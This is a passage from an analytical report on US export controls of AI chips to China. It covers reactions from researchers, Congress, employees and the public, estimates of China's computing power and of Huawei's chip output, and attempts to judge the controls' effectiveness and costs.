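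The restriction became public on 29 May. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from two IEEE editorial boards, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. On 2 June the IEEE lifted the restriction, saying that the Commerce Department had clarified what the rules required. The protest had helped to correct the IEEE's overcautious reading of the control, but Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

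A similar dispute broke out in March 2026 over NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It concerned sanctions, which restrict dealings with listed people and organisations, rather than export licences. NeurIPS had said it would not accept papers from sanctioned institutions, which effectively excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. By 26 March, senior researchers had resigned and the China Computer Federation had urged its members to disengage unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

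The NeurIPS organisers apologised on 27 March, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS (2026) said its handbook had linked to a government search tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. Some American sanctions lists prohibit nearly all dealings with an organisation, while others restrict only certain activities, such as buying its shares. NeurIPS corrected the link and welcomed submissions from all "compliant institutions and individuals".

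The dispute continued. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, had announced a boycott on the day of the apology. Three weeks later it was still refusing to count papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 when it assessed scientists' work, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Although the protest had restored his right to submit a paper, one Chinese researcher told the publication that he was struggling to decide whether to do so, partly because his collaborators in other regions and companies had different priorities.

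The IEEE and NeurIPS could both reverse their restrictions within days, without BIS or Congress changing any rules, because those restrictions had gone further than the law required.

### Bills against research with China

Researchers have also fought restrictions in Congress. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology and AI research and development with Chinese institutions. Critics warned that the import ban could make downloading DeepSeek's published weights a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The bill stalled, but most bills do, so the criticism may have made little difference.

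The SAFE Research Act came closer to becoming law. The House included it in its version of the annual defence bill in September 2025. It would have denied federal research money to scientists who had recently collaborated with institutions linked to China and other rival countries, and a joint paper could have counted as collaboration. Hundreds of academics signed a letter calling it far too broad, and university associations lobbied against it. That December, negotiators left it out of the final bill, along with the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed.

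### Employees

The best-known protest by AI employees was about military work, not exports. Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018, and 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles, as Belfield describes. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

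A second protest at Google in 2018 was closer to an export dispute. In August, employees learned that the company was secretly developing a censored search engine for China, and they circulated another open letter. Google later ended the project under pressure from its staff, politicians and human-rights groups. Two of the employees called case-by-case protest "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", because they could oppose only the projects they found out about.

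No employee campaign of that size over AI export policy has become public. One likely reason is that ECRA keeps licence applications confidential and few people inside a chip company see them. Another is that many chip-company employees own shares whose value rises with sales, so they could lose money by protesting against exports.

The researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that Anthropic's description of China as an adversarial nation accounted for about 40 per cent of his decision. Anthropic continued to lobby for tighter chip controls after he left.

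Open dissent by BIS staff is also rare. Officials have instead spoken to reporters anonymously, as some did when Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 licences quickly. These accounts gave lawmakers questions to ask at hearings, but there is no sign that the accounts stopped any licence.

In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for more government action. The letter shows that organised employees sometimes want the government to intervene in their industry, but it's weak evidence of what the signatories thought about chip sales because its main subject was the speed of AI development.

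The largest employee campaign during the export-control crisis of November 2026 sought to bring Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive after he resigned. A petition for his return gathered more than 170,000 signatures. Its organisers said over 8,800 came from Nvidia employees, about a fifth of the workforce, according to CBS News' *Petition to bring back Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*. The totals are uncertain because some people whose names appeared on the petition denied signing it. Nader Khalil, a senior employee, wrote to the board that "irreplaceable talent" was considering leaving, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter*.

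Belfield thought this kind of threat gave AI workers their power, and on 23 November the board reinstated Huang. But only days earlier, when it already knew about the employees' campaign, the board had rejected his offer to return. Between the rejection and the reinstatement, President Trump pressed for Huang's return. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, as quoted by Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump had an interest in taking credit, but the timing supports his claim. The employees may have made the decision easier for the board to defend.

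### What Americans think about selling chips to China

Most Americans say they want to restrict sales of advanced technology to China, but the size of the majority depends on the question. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, commissioned the most detailed poll on the subject. *Export Control Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, covers the chip bills before Congress. Verasight asked a broader question in *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) and let people say they had no preference.

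| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, 9–15 April 2025 | Do you approve of policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI? | 40% approve, 17% disapprove, 44% neither |
| American Compass | 1,000 people, matched to registered voters, 1–5 May 2026 | Should the US sell China its most advanced AI chips, only less advanced ones, or none? | 9% most advanced, 33% less advanced only, 58% none |
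| AIPI | 1,023 likely voters, 18 June 2026 | Which matters more, helping American companies sell more technology or restricting sales when security needs it? | 64% restricting, 25% selling, 11% not sure |

American Compass gave respondents arguments for and against selling, which makes its question fairer than many sponsored ones. Its pollster, YouGov, first asked whether to sell AI chips to China at all, then offered chips "a year or two behind" as a compromise. That description fits the H200 reasonably well, so about 42 per cent would have accepted sales like those BIS began to consider in January 2026, or looser ones. But respondents had to choose a side, whereas the Verasight poll let them choose neither, and the largest group did.

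American Compass's figures show support for a complete ban at 67 per cent among Republicans, 55 per cent among independents and exactly 50 per cent among Democrats, so its claim of a majority in every party is a slight overstatement. Support was 39 per cent among the youngest adults, though that group had only 122 people. Hardly anyone in any group wanted to sell China the most advanced chips.

The AIPI poll found 60 per cent support for the Chip Security Act, 63 per cent for the MATCH Act and 66 per cent for the AI OVERWATCH Act, with 13 to 15 per cent opposed. The questions described each bill's purpose in a sentence and gave no argument against it. Respondents heard that the MATCH Act would make allied companies follow "the same rules" as American ones, but not that the Dutch government objected to it. Even without hearing opposing arguments, 21 to 24 per cent were unsure. The results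 show that the bills' aims are popular, but not how support would hold up in a debate.

Americans also support restrictions when asked older and broader survey questions. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 69 per cent of Americans support prohibiting American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, including 87 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats. The share was similar in 2025.

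Few people appear to treat the issue as urgent, however. In a poll before the 2026 midterm elections, about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Many also misjudge or are unsure which country is ahead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to name China as the United States when asked which was more advanced in AI. A voter who thinks China is ahead might see chip controls as urgent or as pointless, so a poll only about the controls can't show why people support them.

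### How far opinion moved Congress in November 2026

Public opinion alone probably did not drive Congress. The Chicago Council found about the same support for restrictions in 2025, but Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, and most Republicans stayed quiet when the administration allowed H200 sales weeks later, according to The Business Times.

The bills were already advancing before the Nvidia scandal. By mid-July 2026, lawmakers were trying to put all three chip measures into the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). But Kasanmascheff reports that on 23 November the defence bill the House had passed still contained nothing comparable to the Senate's proposed ban on some chip exports.

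The scandal was the first of two events in November that changed the politics of chip exports. It made it much harder for Nvidia's allies to defend the company. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on the day Huang resigned that consensus was growing on limits to chip exports, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits very likely. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, said the bills had clearly gained momentum, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*.

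The second was the midterm election, in which Democrats won both chambers. Voters influenced export policy here mostly through other issues. Democrats had campaigned partly against the AI industry and its data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Their victory gave outgoing Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms of chip controls while they still ran Congress. It also weakened Trump's hold on his party. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes China policy as the first area in which Republicans openly broke with him after the election.

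The scandal and the election came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. None of the polls listed above was taken after either event, so they would miss any late shift in opinion on chip sales. It is more likely that public opinion made it politically safe for members of both parties to support restrictions, and the scandal gave them a reason to do so quickly.

Eastland reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November, the day before Huang testified to the House, that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, which had been optional. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that tracking might not be technically feasible.

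The three bills' chances had improved greatly since the summer. In early December 2026 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said the chance of at least two passing was as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted its military spending.

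Researchers have mostly pushed for looser restrictions on papers, reviewers and collaboration, while public opinion has helped supporters of tighter controls on chips. The public also seems to treat technology sales differently from academic exchange. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* reported in May 2026 that 7 in 10 Americans wanted to prohibit sales of sensitive technology to China, but that 53 per cent opposed limiting the number of Chinese students in the United States.

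## Judging whether the controls work

In late 2026, the lawmakers who wanted tighter chip controls and the companies that opposed them often cited the same facts. Huawei's growing sales suggest both that China is replacing American chips and that Chinese companies can't get the American chips they prefer. To judge a control, an analyst has to state its aim, choose a measure that fits the aim, and estimate what would have happened without the control. The last step is the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had stayed free to buy any chip after 2022.

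Sales of the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit the October 2023 limits, illustrate how judgments of the controls depend on the measure used. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025. Their combined calculating speed equals that of about 224,000 H100s. The research organisation Epoch AI puts their total price at almost $18 billion in *Diversion and resale* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, the same money would have bought about 720,000 H100s. By this estimate, the limit deprived Chinese buyers of about two-thirds of the computing power they could have used to train models.

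However, the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as almost 1.8 million H100s, about two and a half times as many as the 720,000 H100s the same money would have bought without the limit. The control therefore worked fairly well if BIS wanted to hold back the training of large models, but badly if it wanted to hold back running them for small numbers of users. The comparison also assumes that Nvidia could have supplied that many more H100s, which is doubtful because buyers everywhere were competing for them.

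Officials have given the controls several aims, and each needs its own measure:

| Aim | Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from China's military | Chips in military use | The purchases are secret, and BIS hasn't said how much computing power the weapons need |
| Slow China's development of advanced AI | How far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones | Better methods and data also change the gap |
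| Keep an American lead in computing power | Each country's stock of chips | Nobody knows how much Chinese companies rent abroad |
| Hold back China's chip industry | Output and quality of Chinese chips | China was already subsidising the industry |
| Gain bargaining power | What China concedes | Negotiators rarely say what they traded for what |

The 2025 research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the proper aims of American export controls as an open question. It also recommends research on possible side effects, such as developers improving training methods faster because they have fewer chips.

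### How much computing power China has

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it understates how useful the H20 is for running models. ChinaTalk adds up four sources of supply, roughly to the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
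| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | About 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because it comes largely from the accounts of public companies. About a third of these imports were A800s and H800s, which Nvidia sold during the year BIS took to restrict them. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the Chinese total.

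ChinaTalk estimated the number of smuggled and rented chips with simulations that repeatedly drew each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range and recorded the spread of totals. The results depend heavily on those ranges. News of the Super Micro case alone raised the middle estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

The total is about 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Google alone owns about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ChinaTalk's overall range may be wider than necessary. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, and the true total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. However, ChinaTalk made no allowance for worn-out chips.

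Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 raises China's share only to 15 per cent. Leaving out rented chips matters much more, lowering the share to 9 per cent. That is close to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records to find that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. But *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that the rented computing power could be anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. At the top of that range, Chinese companies could use more than half the world's total. The upper figure is a maximum, not a likely amount, but no public record rules it out.

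Most of the industry thought renting was legal until November 2026, so these chips are evidence of gaps in the earlier controls more than of poor enforcement by BIS. The new rule could restrict much of this renting. At its limit of about 758 H100s per data centre, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres to rent a million H100-equivalents without anyone obtaining a licence.

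Two cross-checks support a total of this size. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's developers need for the models they train and run, and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare figures until they had finished, though the second analyst concedes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech by a Chinese official that gave the country's AI computing power as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

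Direct observation would be better, but it covers only a small part of China's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared a database of publicly known systems with a market research firm's estimate of the total and found that the database covered only 10 to 20 per cent. Chinese owners have a reason to hide large systems, particularly those that contain smuggled chips.

A country's total is also a poor guide to the largest model it can train, since a developer needs many chips working together. The Chinese site that Epoch AI has examined most closely is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company statements that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

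These shares will go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. To keep its share, China would have to increase the computing power it obtains just as fast, so its stock can grow a great deal while its share falls.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million of its Ascend AI processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 processors would have as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's expected output of 5.9 million chips is equivalent to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of almost exactly 880,000 American chips to China. If they had all arrived, they would have provided at least as much computing power as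 Huawei's expected output for the year.

Other figures for Huawei's output are hard to compare because some count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who expected up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including those already in stock. Huawei's leading chips contain two dies each, so 1.6 million dies might make only 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's higher figure agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own plans.

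SMIC makes the processor dies without EUV lithography machines, so it can't pack transistors as closely as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next chips. Huawei can make up for this with more silicon, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly:

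share without a defect = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

With an average of one defect per 500 square millimetres, about 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies. This is probably why Huawei switched from the larger size in its main chip of 2025 to the smaller size in that chip's successor.

Even so, SMIC's capacity for processor dies is not the main limit. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If all of them went to Ascend, Huawei could get tens of millions of dies a year. But SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals, such as Cambricon, which was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. SMIC is also slow.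 An Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

The tighter limit is memory. Epoch AI traces Huawei's expected output for 2026 to these sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
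| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stockpiled or smuggled from abroad | 510,000 |
| HBM made in China | 240,000 |

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. That stockpile hid the effect of the control for almost two years, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, or roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

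Epoch AI also divides this gap into two causes, the supply of HBM and the calculating speed each company gets from a gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much speed from each gigabyte. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore about 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply falls to 11 times, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly, but its advantage in speed per gigabyte rises to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. If this is right, restrictions on memory will matter less by then, and restrictions on the tools for making faster processors will matter more.

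These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT can expand, which its own managers may not know. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than four times all the computing power China had in 2025.

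### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed Chinese account of the lag comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who answered investors' questions in private for about four hours in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. He put China 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with one-twentieth of the computing power, according to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the lag as 6 to 18 months. Nobody has independently confirmed the whole transcript (Spider's Web, *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko*, 2026).

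Liang reportedly blamed the lag on a shortage of computing power rather than a lack of talent. He said the shortage affected the quality of models, the number of experiments a company could run and its ability to keep its best specialists. He was raising money at the time, and investors' money can help fix a chip shortage, so the explanation was convenient for him. But he was speaking privately, and his diagnosis contradicted the popular story that DeepSeek had made the controls irrelevant. In 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells the chips that would replace Nvidia's, so it has more reason than DeepSeek to play down the shortage.

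The measured lag can be shorter on tests of particular skills. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. A developer can focus its training on one skill, so a narrow test doesn't show how far behind a model is in general.

People also often measure China's lag by the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. This can mislead because some open models are American or European, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed or publish it months after finishing it. The gap also depends on when American companies release their models. It is useful for judging what an attacker could download, but a test of the chip controls should compare each country's best models, open or closed, by the date their developers finished them.

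A simple calculation suggests that computing power explains only part of the lag. Suppose the leading American developers' computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the pace of chip sales worldwide. A company with one-twentieth as much then has what they had some years earlier:

lag in years = log(20) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 3.3

Liang's estimate is less than half of that. Chinese developers must be making up the rest by other means, such as better methods, rented chips that the figure leaves out, or training on American models' answers. The controls could therefore be severely restricting computing power but delaying models much less.

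DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because the H800s it used were almost as good for training as H100s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) nevertheless cites DeepSeek's use of H800s as evidence that better algorithms can overcome limits on hardware, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's models as innovation under constraint.

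A better test came from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was possible. The calculations needed to train a model are roughly six times the number of weights it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training text:

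6 × 48 billion weights × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 10^25 operations

At the efficiency Huawei has reported, 50,000 older Ascend chips would take about 33 days to train LongCat. The claim is therefore plausible, though nobody outside the company can verify it. LongCat performs as well as smaller American models but not as well as the best ones, and its training used about a tenth of the computation at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied.

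Larger models would be possible but slow to train. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory finish in about five days. The main run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power used to develop a model, so slower chips also delay the experiments that come before it. Cunningham concludes that the controls increasingly affect the cost and design of Chinese models more than whether developers can build them.

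Whether a longer Chinese lag makes AI safer is a separate question. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model of AI races. Teams differ in ability, and each chooses how much of its advantage to give up for safety. The team that is furthest ahead after that choice wins, and a careless winner causes a disaster. Teams take fewer risks when differences in ability matter more, because cutting corners on safety is then less likely to change who wins. This result supports controls that widen a lead. But the model does not include export controls or their most disputed effects, retaliation and the growth of a rival's own industry.

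### What happened to companies

The best-known study of American suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues. It covers American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than the movement of the wider market would predict. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, and $130 billion in total.

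Suppliers also became more likely to stop selling to Chinese companies that the controls did not name. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with others at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people.

Changes in share prices reflect what investors expected when they heard the news, and those expectations can be wrong. The study also covers controls on particular Chinese companies in general, so its results may not apply to AI chips. Demand for those chips was so strong after 2022 that Nvidia grew rapidly while losing most of its Chinese sales.

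*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a contrary study of 30 semiconductor companies, which found no evidence that export controls had held back innovation at the affected companies. Those companies spent more on research and filed more patents. The paper takes this as a sign that controls made them stronger, but the findings don't justify that conclusion. A company that loses a supplier or a market may have to spend more on research just to recover, and patent counts don't measure the quality of inventions. Thirty companies are also too few to separate the effect of controls from that of subsidies or the AI boom.

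Revenue is another possible measure of how the controls affect Chinese AI developers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI. A shortage of chips to serve customers could explain part of the gap, but so could lower prices and free models. Comparing otherwise similar Chinese developers with different access to restricted chips would be a more direct way to estimate the controls' effect, but no study has done this yet.

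### Whether controls bind or speed up substitution

People who argue that the controls work point to shortages in Chinese chip production. Huawei is short of advanced memory, and SMIC can't get the best lithography machines. The United States and its allies restrict exports of both. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that because of the restrictions on tools, Chinese companies can't make enough AI chips to meet demand at home, let alone abroad. On this view, selling China more American chips would add to its computing power without taking many sales from Huawei, which already sells every AI chip it makes.

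The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That number of chips is plausible, since companies had asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million. Smuggling also suggests that buyers can't easily replace these chips, because they pay high prices and take legal risks to get them.

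One argument that the controls help China replace foreign chips is that they redirect money to Chinese suppliers. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, whose shares rose almost 500 per cent on their first day of trading. Without the controls, much of this money would probably have gone to Nvidia and to the South Korean companies that make most of the world's HBM. Chinese suppliers can now spend it on new factories.

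Customers also help a chipmaker to improve. Epoch AI, which doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade, explains that leading AI developers push a chip to its limits and expose faults in its software. The manufacturer fixes the faults and uses what it has learned to design its next chip, which attracts more developers. Nvidia has benefited from this cycle for years, and the controls push Chinese developers into starting one with Huawei. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used to train them. If those models are designed for Chinese hardware, foreign users may eventually want the hardware too.

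The two cases partly concern different controls. Restrictions on finished chips give Chinese buyers a reason to buy domestic ones, while restrictions on memory and tools limit how many chips Chinese companies can make. If the United States stopped selling chips but let China buy every tool, China would probably replace American chips with its own much faster. Evidence that Huawei is struggling therefore supports the controls on tools and memory more directly than the controls on chips.

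They also differ over what Beijing would have done without the controls. The Institute for Progress expects the Chinese government to create demand for Huawei whatever Washington allows, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's limits on the H200 in 2026 support this. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first sizeable deliveries arrived in August, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. If Beijing would have protected Huawei anyway, the controls aren't to blame for substitution.

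Some findings would help to separate the two accounts:

| Evidence | If controls bind | If they speed up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output once foreign memory runs out | It stalls or falls in 2027 | It keeps growing on Chinese memory |
| Chips for the most important training runs | Developers use Nvidia whenever they can | Developers choose Chinese chips |
| Price of smuggled Nvidia chips | Buyers keep paying far above the normal price | The extra price shrinks as Chinese chips improve |
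| Progress across the chip industry | Slowest in the restricted parts | Fastest in the restricted parts |

So far, the evidence on training favours the first account. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when even engineers Huawei sent couldn't complete a run. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training. LongCat is the main counterexample.

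Substitution has gone much further in running models than in training them. Roughly four of Huawei's newest chips can match one GB300 when answering users, compared with eight to ten for training. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek could plausibly serve all its paying customers with the 16,000 Huawei chips that Liang says it has. Huawei's 2027 output will be a more informative test than its 2026 output, which still depended on the foreign stockpile.

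Both accounts may be right, but about different years. Suppose the United States withholds three million H200s and this makes Huawei grow faster. On the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, all the chips China makes until 2028 or 2029 would amount to less than the three million H200s it lost, even if the controls caused all of that production. On Epoch AI's most optimistic forecast, Huawei could make several times the lost amount in 2030 alone. People who expect the decisive advances in AI before 2029 therefore have a good reason to support the controls, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about how the controls help Huawei.

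### What the controls cost

Lost sales are the most visible cost of export controls, but they are easy to exaggerate. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it can use the same factory capacity to make chips for other buyers, provided there is enough demand. The Institute for Progress says that TSMC and the main HBM suppliers couldn't meet demand in 2026, and that some customers were offering double the usual price. It argues that the 250,000 H200s made for China by then had probably displaced chips for American buyers. When supply is this short, a ban on chip sales costs the seller little. It would cost much more if demand elsewhere fell, or if the seller had already made a special version for China, as Nvidia had with the H20.

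Companies can lose customers permanently as well as temporarily. Market share is a poor guide to permanent losses because other things can change while controls are in force, as they did in the satellite industry. A better sign would be buyers outside the United States and China choosing Huawei because they fear that Washington will cut them off. Huawei can't yet supply many of them, so these losses may appear only after its output grows.

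The controls raise what Chinese companies spend on electricity and equipment. Huawei's Horinger data centre uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about two-thirds more than a typical H100 server uses per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 for each H100-equivalent. This expense is intended if the controls aim to slow China down, but it is an unwanted side effect if they aim only to keep chips from the military, because most of the users are ordinary businesses.

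Retaliation spreads the cost of export controls to industries unrelated to AI, as carmakers found when China restricted rare earth exports in 2025. That cost is hard to attribute to any one measure, because the dispute was about tariffs as well as chips. A fair estimate would include the stockpiles and new mines that other countries now pay for in case it happens again. China also has reason to be cautious, since Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American one to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

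Of the harms export controls cause, the harm to research is the hardest to measure. The IEEE's limits on Huawei reviewers were public, and it dropped them within days, but a scientist who avoids a Chinese co-author for fear of breaking the rules leaves no record. Researchers could estimate the effect by comparing how often American and Chinese scientists co-author papers in restricted fields and in similar unrestricted ones, before and after each new rule. This comparison would still miss students who chose to study in another country because they expected trouble over deemed exports.
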